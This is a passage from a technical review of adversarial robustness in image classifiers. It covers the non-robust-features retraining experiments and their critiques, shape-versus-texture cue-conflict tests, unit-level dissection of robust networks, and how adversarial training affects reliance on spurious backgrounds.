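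Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Robust accuracy was about 19% at the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12% against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. Without random flips and crops of the training images, the $\ell_2$ figure fell to 8%, so the features in the data can't be the only source of the robustness.

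In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 after training on the rebuilt images, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. This is a much harder test, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, about seven times the smaller budget in the table. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. Either rebuilding the images introduces these features, or the robust network itself uses some.

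### Relabelling perturbed images

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a small change that made an ordinary network output that class. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, the version with nine broad classes. They then labeled the changed image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like nearly untouched photographs with wrong labels.

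In one version, the target class was chosen at random. A network trained on that set classified 63.3% of unedited, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and another reached 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. In the other version, every label moved to the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer". Networks trained on this version scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Ordinary training gives 95.3% and 96.6%.

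The shifted labels make this a strict test, because a network that learned from what a person sees in these pictures would call cats deer and get nearly every normal test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the changes, the network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5%. Small changes aimed at a robust network add little that predicts the target class, so the visible content predicted the labels best.

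*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected comments and replications for the online journal *Distill*. None of the replications failed, although two of the people who ran them had been sceptical at first. One of them, Nakkiran, reported a less one-sided result with $\ell_\infty$ changes in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). His network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted one 40.4%. It had learned from the non-robust features, but it relied on the visible picture more often. Which kind of feature has more influence seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

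In the version with random labels, a small change towards "cat" could add a faint trace of the features that people use, such as the outline of an ear, and a network might learn from that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A classifier limited to those ten classified 23.5% of normal test images correctly after training on the random labels, but only 6.8%, less than guessing, after training on the shifted ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the random-label result, perhaps more than such a simple classifier could pick up, but not the shifted-label result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the shifted labels largely to deal with this problem.

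The loophole also affects a recent test on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of scans and slides, using random labels and $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. The new networks scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, though some of this accuracy may come from leakage.

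Mouton and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, which mostly don't use such features. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on slides with blur, noise and other artificial damage. Accuracy on damaged images improved for four of the five image sets, the exception being the pneumonia X-rays. Since the images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, the results may not apply to differences between hospitals.

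Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, concluded that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes to the images, and that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63% accuracy, and ran it on the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, unaltered, and used its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. He also used a handwritten-digit network to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

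Engstrom and colleagues answered that useful features pass from one network to the next, as they had hypothesized. In their example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs labels a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs. This is a reasonable answer, but anyone can see a green background, so success with wrong labels does not show that the features are beyond human recognition. In the experiment with perturbed images, that claim depends on how small the changes were.

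### Bugs as well as features

The title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that adversarial examples are never mere flaws of a particular network. Nakkiran built some that are. To attack a network $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ on the same task and searched for a small change that lowers

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The change has to fool $f$ while the other ten networks keep giving the right answer.

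With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's changes to images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD, by comparison, fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he trained a network on the altered images with shifted labels, it classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly, so the changes contained almost nothing useful about the target class.

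He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data have no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify images.

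In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that repairing a network's flaws would therefore not remove them all. A separate theory is that superposition causes some adversarial examples.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks use features of the data and how often they are bugs. They trained four more networks from different random starting weights and checked how far an attack on the original network changed the outputs of the others. They counted the attack as using features if those outputs changed as they would for a real change of class, and as a bug if they barely changed. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets used features.

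Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also separated the two kinds of adversarial example. After these edits, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time and went back to the original class 86% of the time. This supports the distinction, but the method would also count a useful feature as a bug if only one of the networks happened to learn it.

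Adversarial training protected against both kinds. Some of a rise in robust accuracy may come from removing bugs, so the rise is weak evidence that a network's features have changed.

### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful when networks learn without labels. They trained networks on edited CIFAR-10 images using three such methods. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

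This ratio was at least 0.79 with every method for images rebuilt from a robust network, but fell as low as 0.31 for images with non-robust features. The reverse also held, as non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning and 19% under training with labels. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

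Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features. This conclusion depends on their definition of a truly useful feature as one that works under every training method. Some of the failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that the non-robust part of an image is tiny and a network can fill in hidden patches quite well without it. The results do show that the data alone do not determine which non-robust features a network learns. The results matter less to someone who wants to explain a particular classifier, because a shortcut that only this classifier uses still affects its answers.

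### Faithful and meaningful explanations

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Methods that force explanations to look tidy would then hide part of what the model uses. The argument depends on the assumptions that people can't make sense of non-robust features, that a faithful explanation has to include them, and that ordinary networks rely on them.

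The definition of a non-robust feature mentions an attacker's budget but not people. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed how much this leaves open. For a linear feature $f(x)=a^\top x/\sigma_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data, the link to the label that survives an attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_\star}{\sigma_a}.$$

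Suppose the weights $a$ respond to cats' ears, and someone adds to them a pattern of static that hardly ever occurs in photographs. The feature's values on photographs barely change, so it stays useful. But $\|a\|_\star$ grows, and an attacker can now reverse the feature by adding static to an image. The feature is now non-robust, although a person would understand everything useful about it. Features like this cannot explain the result with shifted labels, as Goh acknowledges, because the ears would still indicate the wrong class. They do show that a feature can be non-robust without being meaningless to people.

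Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call such features entangled with robust ones. To check this, they trained networks on images perturbed and relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing.

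With random labels, the CIFAR-10 networks scored 21% to 23%, where guessing gives 10%. With shifted labels, which guard against leakage, they scored 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, the scores were 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with shifted labels. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small, and the test depends on the rebuilt images having no non-robust features. If Crawford and colleagues are right that such images still contain some, the networks could have used those instead. Entanglement is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show conclusively that it occurs.

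The argument also depends on what "meaningful" requires. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave an example of networks that learned from only the finest (high-frequency) detail in images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted it as another case of learning from data that look meaningless. A person shown only that detail might not recognise the animal in the picture, but could still understand that the network relies on fine detail. The argument is therefore stronger against explanations that point to recognisable things in a picture than against explanations in words or mathematics.

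If faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, then requiring a faithful explanation to include every feature is also too strict. An explanation could list the features that people recognise and include an estimate of how much of the output those features don't explain. It would be incomplete but not misleading, and how much it left out would depend on how heavily the network relies on non-robust features.

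Retraining gives only indirect evidence of how much a network trained on normal photographs relies on non-robust features. It shows that a network can learn from these features when nothing else in the training data predicts the label, whereas normal photographs contain both robust and non-robust features. The original network does respond to non-robust features, because the attacks changed its answers, and the success of the new networks shows that the attacks' edits to the images contained real information about the classes. But the experiment doesn't measure how many of the original network's correct answers depend on this information.

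For more direct evidence, Springer and colleagues took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy on normal test images and tested it, without retraining, on images rebuilt from robust networks. It got 75% right when the robust network was trained with a perturbation budget of 0.25, and 69% when the budget was 0.5. An ordinary network can apparently classify most images using robust features when non-robust ones are missing. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the rebuilt images also look odd, which lowers accuracy, and may keep some non-robust features, which would raise it.

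## Cue tests and unit labels: what robust image classifiers respond to

The retraining experiments defined features as robust or non-robust by what an attacker could do to them, with no need to describe what they looked like. Other researchers start from properties that people can name, such as an object's shape or surface texture. They edit test images so that these properties conflict or disappear, then record how a network's answers change. They don't retrain the network on the edited images, so the results apply to the original network.

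### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced the best known of these tests, the cue-conflict test. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one photograph with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories, including cats, clocks, knives and trucks.

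If a network gives the shape's label for $n_s$ images and the texture's label for $n_t$, its shape preference is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The percentages here exclude images given any other label. People labeled the images by shape 96% of the time. Four networks with ordinary ImageNet training did so between 17% and 43% of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. That result is harder to interpret, because a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings simply because they are unfamiliar. This is less of a problem with cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

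The preference depends heavily on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images classified by shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches, which can't use long-range shape. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary images but only 10% of stylized ones, so the repainting had removed most of the local cues.

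Milder edits to training images can also increase a network's preference for shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) distorted the images' colours, added blur and noise, and cropped them less tightly. Together with longer training, this raised a ResNet-50's shape preference from 20% to 62%. They also found that the later layers of networks that classified images mostly by texture still contained information about shape. Training can therefore change which information determines a network's answer without changing much of the information available inside it.

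### Robust networks on the same test

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately changed the textures in the training data. Adversarial training has a similar effect on this test, although it doesn't target texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. On average, the predictions of the robust versions, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, matched the shape 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary versions.

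Chen and colleagues then removed one cue at a time from photographs that both the ordinary and robust versions of a network had classified correctly. Cutting a picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the object's overall shape but keeps most of the texture. Applying random painting styles, converting the picture to pure black and white, and reducing the object to a silhouette remove texture to different degrees. Each table cell lists the ordinary network's result first and the robust network's second. The first row gives shape preference and the others give accuracy, all in per cent.

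| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 26 → 65 | 25 → 66 | 22 → 70 |
| Shuffled pieces | 35 → 17 | 50 → 31 | 58 → 34 |
| Random styles | 6 → 9 | 14 → 13 | 11 → 16 |
| Black and white | 20 → 35 | 43 → 45 | 17 → 54 |
| Silhouettes | 8 → 9 | 10 → 24 | 4 → 22 |
| Common corruptions | 35 → 45 | 58 → 39 | 57 → 49 |

The robust networks did worse on shuffled pictures and mostly better on pictures without texture. This supports the cue-conflict result with images whose cues do not conflict. The gains were uneven, and even the best robust network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

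The last row averages results on 15 kinds of image damage from the ImageNet-C benchmark, including noise, blur and bad weather. Only AlexNet's average improved. The averages combine large gains and losses. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25% to 51% on images blurred as if through frosted glass, but lowered it from 64% to 4% in fog and from 62% to 3% at low contrast. Fog leaves an object's outline in place but makes it fainter, so a network trained to ignore small differences between pixel values may miss it.

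Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76% to 58% for ResNet-50, and a less accurate classifier might rely less on texture for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested this on smaller datasets in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* by including a deliberately undertrained network. On stylized pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ordinary network got 7.3% right and the undertrained one 7.2%. Networks trained against PGD got 18% to 21%, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference. On the larger pictures of Caltech-256, the gain was smaller, from 17% to between 20% and 23%.

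One of Zhang and Zhu's networks, trained with a very small $\ell_\infty$ budget, correctly classified 18% of the stylized Tiny ImageNet pictures, although it withstood the test attack on only 0.2% of images. A shift away from texture evidently doesn't require much robustness. Small budgets were also enough to produce perceptually aligned gradients.

The effect extends to transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, measured the percentage of cue-conflict images that received the shape's label, counting images that received neither label in the total. Adversarial training raised this percentage from 26% to 47% in the transformer XCiT-S12. In a ResNet-50 of about the same size, it rose from 17% to 43% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and to 44%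 with an $\ell_2$ budget. People gave the shape's label to 78% of the images.

### What single units detect

Network Dissection is a method for labelling the units inside a network, where a unit is one filter together with its map of activations across the image. It uses pictures in which people have marked the regions that show each of about 1,400 concepts. These include objects, parts of objects, scenes, textures, colours and materials. For each unit and concept, the method computes the overlap

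$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|},$$

where $A$ is the area in which the unit is strongly active and $C$ is the area that people marked. If a unit is active on 80 pixels, a dog covers 100 and the two areas share 60, the score is $60/120=0.5$. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of object detectors in GoogLeNet by 20% and part detectors by 26%, although a network that prefers shape might be expected to have more of both. Colour detectors increased by 102% and texture detectors by 34%. Across the three architectures, between 10% and 15% of the units they examined shifted to these simpler features.

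The remaining object detectors also tended to respond to simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats than the ordinary AlexNet, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings, which are usually background. Each of its units matched an average of 22.4 concepts with an overlap of at least 0.01, compared with 26.1 in the ordinary network.

The filters became smoother in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. A smooth filter averages out noise in single pixels. When Chen and colleagues added such noise to photographs, it passed through the first layer of the ordinary AlexNet but barely changed the output of the robust one's first layer. In ResNet-50, the filters became slightly less smooth on average across all layers, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation.

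Training on stylized images shifted the units in the same direction. The ResNet-50 trained only on these images had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than an ordinary one. Further training on normal photographs restored both the object detectors and the preference for texture. Simpler units and a preference for shape therefore occurred together under two quite different kinds of training.

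### How simple units add up to shape

A unit's label describes what activates that unit, but the network's classification depends on how later layers combine many units. A bottle's outline is a particular arrangement of edges, so a network can recognise it by combining edge and band detectors, none of which detects bottles on its own.

Chen and colleagues tested what the units contribute by switching them off one at a time and counting how many cue-conflict images lost their shape or texture label. In the ordinary AlexNet, switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, the two numbers were about equal. For example, switching off a unit labelled "banded", which is a texture, changed 17 shape answers and 19 texture answers. This unit helped the network recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture.

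The labels are also less precise than they sound. The "banded" unit's overlap with the regions people had marked as banded was only 0.04. The list of concepts lacks single lines and silhouettes, which Chen and colleagues suggest adding, so a unit that responds to contours may be labeled as the nearest texture. Conversely, a unit labeled as a dog detector may be responding to fur, and some of the object detectors that disappeared may have been mislabeled in this way.

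The counts are therefore weak evidence that robust networks contain less information about objects. But they are evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes single units correspond to the objects people see in a picture. If a robust network represents those objects, it seems to do so mainly in combinations of units.

### Matching a whole representation

Engstrom and colleagues studied such combinations with the method Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. They adjusted the pixels of a source image until its last-layer activations matched those of a target image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could match the activations closely while the picture still looked like the source, but with an adversarially trained one, the picture came to resemble the target. This also worked when they started from random noise, and for targets from classes not in the training data.

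They then limited how much the source image could change. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's activations close to the target's. The robust network's activations came close only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training therefore affects the activations well beyond the range of image changes in which it directly constrains the network.

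Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks confidently classify a huge range of patterns, most of them unlike any photograph. Those patterns only had to raise the score for one class, which leaves many combinations of activations open. Matching every activation in a layer is a much stricter requirement, so this finding is compatible with that of Engstrom and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and experiments with human observers are a better test.

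### Removing a cue instead of creating a conflict

The cue-conflict test shows whether a network follows shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. In a normal photograph they indicate the same class, and a network that follows texture in a conflict might still need shape to classify the photograph correctly.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to the test images. The added textures include colours and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shapes.

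Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Cutting an image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, and using a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the form of a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Twenty human participants kept 98%, 97% and 76% on the same three tests.

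They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A newer training recipe raised the 28% to 62%, so the architecture alone doesn't determine what they rely on. The type of image also matters. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

This comparison assumes that the edits are equally severe, but shuffling small pieces may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is

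$$1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. That reverses the ranking.

This correction has problems too. Blurring weakens edges, and by one of the measures Jiang and colleagues used, it preserved only 57% of the edge structure. Different measurements might also have matched the edits differently. The ranking of shape and texture in ordinary networks remains unsettled because it depends on how researchers remove each cue.

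Neither group tested adversarially trained networks, but Kim, Lee and colleagues did in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), and their results challenge the earlier findings more directly. They point out that shape preference is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score could therefore rise because a network got worse at texture, even if it got no better at shape. Gavrikov and colleagues' counts partly answer this objection, since the share of all images that got the shape's label more than doubled in ResNet-50.

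The test also limits the answers a network can give. When Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet label as an answer, convolutional networks' top label matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate images for each cue. It uses classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, or mainly by texture, such as strawberries. If the correct label for image $i$ comes in place $r_i$ in the network's ranking of all labels, the sensitivity to a cue is

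$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

so second place earns $1/2$ and hundredth place $1/100$. They tested twelve ResNet-50 networks trained with different amounts of adversarial noise. The old test showed a clear rise in shape preference. The new one showed no significant change ($p=0.49$), and adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to either cue.

This result deserves some caution because Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training should affect neither cue, and they count the absence of a change as evidence that their test works. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that there is no effect. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score includes the general loss of accuracy from adversarial training, while Chen and colleagues excluded much of that loss by using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Both results could be true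 if robust networks rely less on texture than ordinary ones but are no better at recognising shapes overall.

### Does more shape mean more human?

A high score on the cue-conflict test doesn't show that a network sees shapes as people do. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on pictures in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden shape that people spot easily. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which scores high on cue conflict, named the shape in only 14% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained network's shape preference stayed well below the human range, and its activations grouped the pictures by scene instead of by hidden shape.

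Lu and colleagues got better results by imitating how human sight develops. They trained networks first on blurred, pale pictures with only the strongest contrasts, then on gradually clearer ones. One such network reached a shape preference of about 90%, and a version trained on ImageNet named 36% of the hidden shapes. Another version, trained without any attacks, classified 39% of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 11% after ordinary training. Training that withholds faint detail can evidently produce both robustness and a preference for shape, so finding them together doesn't show that one causes the other.

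Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks more like people in some ways and less like them in others. The robust ResNet-50's mistakes matched people's somewhat more closely. But its accuracy on pictures with altered contrast fell from 84% to 29%, while people got 66% right. On drawings made only of edges, it scored 26% and people scored 87%, even though such drawings contain little besides shape.

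Transformers show the same gap. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack that destroys an image's texture but leaves its edges in place. At all but the weakest setting in the comparison, the share of normal accuracy that a vision transformer kept was 8 to 11 percentage points smaller than a convolutional network's, even though the transformer has a stronger preference for shape. A preference for texture is therefore probably not why convolutional networks fail on these images, and preferring shape over texture is apparently not enough to recognise an object from its edges.

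## Spurious cues: backgrounds and training for distribution shift

Shape and texture are mostly properties of the object itself, but the background depends on where the object is, so a network that relies on the background will fail when the object appears somewhere else. Adversarial training does not clearly protect against this failure, and in many tests it made networks rely on backgrounds more. Methods designed for distribution shift do protect against it, at least on standard benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether these methods give a network better features or only change how much weight it puts on the features it already has.

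### Why an attacker can make a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

Here $W$ is random noise, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ puts weight only on the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information beyond them. With enough data and no attacker, training would therefore put no weight on the spurious features.

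As in the earlier argument about gradients, a change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm. The worst attack makes the existing error larger, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

The features and the noise are Gaussian, so the error without an attack is Gaussian too. If its standard deviation is $\sigma_\theta$, its average absolute size is about $0.8\,\sigma_\theta$, and the average loss under attack is about

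$$\sigma_\theta^2+1.6\,\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is smallest at $\theta^{\text{opt}}$. The other two terms grow with the dual norm, so adversarial training can lower the total by reducing the norm, even if the ordinary loss rises slightly.

A model can reduce the norm of its weights by spreading them over more features. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on a core feature and moves half of it to a spurious one. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights falls from 1 to $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}\approx 0.71$, but the $\ell_1$ norm stays at 1. These are the dual norms for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, respectively, so spreading the weight limits an $\ell_2$ attacker but not an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. It limits an $\ell_1$ attacker even more, because the dual norm for $\ell_1$ attacks is the largest single weight, which falls by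 half.

Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the budget is 0.5. In the last row of the table, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so a weight of 1/6 has the same effect on predictions as a weight of 1/2 had before.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Loss, no attack | Loss, $\ell_2$ attack | Loss, $\ell_\infty$ attack |
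|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.035 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 1/2, 1/6 (larger spurious feature) | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Using the spurious feature more than triples the loss without an attack but lowers it under an $\ell_2$ attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it lowers the loss only when the spurious feature has the larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an $\ell_2$ attacker uses the whole budget on them and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The model then does better by using some of each, which forces the attacker to divide the budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker doesn't have to divide the budget, because it can change every feature by the full amount at once. A feature with large values is still safer, because the same change is smaller relative to those values.

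Backgrounds in photographs may well have a large scale in this sense. Grass and water differ greatly in colour over most of a picture, while the details that distinguish two kinds of bird can be small and faint.

In a simulation with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues measured the share of the squared weights that fell on the spurious features. This share rose with the attack budget for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but for $\ell_\infty$ attacks it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. They then randomly changed the correlations between core and spurious features, and performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to core features.

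The paper acknowledges that the theorem has limits. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but in a photograph the two can overlap, as when an object's colour is the spurious feature. It also applies to the adversarial training loss averaged over all possible data, not to the result of training on a limited number of examples.

### Twenty networks on swapped backgrounds

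Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 networks, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each architecture had one network for each of five $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

The first test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a picture of a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the odd look of pasting cannot explain the gap.

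Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger background gap than ordinary networks, compared with five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. The ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

For the Waterbirds test, they froze each network and trained a new final layer on the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

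These results, including the difference between the two norms, fit the linear model, but they could have a different cause from the one in the theorem. Adversarial training may remove fine detail that the network needs to recognise birds. A final layer trained on biased data would then rely more on the background because the bird features have become less useful.

ObjectNet, a more realistic test, contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Because adversarial training generally lowers accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks, but the same ratio for ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect both object and background, stayed roughly constant.

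They conclude that adversarial training does harm specifically when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because some of the extra loss on ObjectNet could come from the odd viewpoints and rotations rather than the backgrounds.

Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture and compared the drops in accuracy. On RIVAL10, a set with ten broad classes, adversarial training with either norm made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only $\ell_2$ training did so. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between finely divided classes, so the scale of the backgrounds is smaller. That would fit the theorem, but they did not measure the scale.

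Another set of wide ResNet-50s gave similar results overall. With the largest $\ell_2$ budget, the background gap was 50% larger than in the ordinary network. However, some $\ell_\infty$ networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than ordinary networks. Under the theorem, $\ell_\infty$ training can ignore a spurious feature, but this cannot explain reduced reliance on backgrounds, because ordinary training already ignores spurious features in the linear model.

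### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation for these exceptions. In their model, ordinary training does use the spurious feature, so an attack can push reliance on it up or down. Each example has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of cases. The separability of a feature measures how far apart its values are for the two classes, relative to the noise:

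$$m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's mean for one class, $-\mu$ its mean for the other, and $\Sigma$ its covariance.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data, shifted every example against that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the shifted examples. This replaces the repeated attacks of adversarial training with a single round that they could analyse exactly. They then compared the two classifiers on balanced test data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

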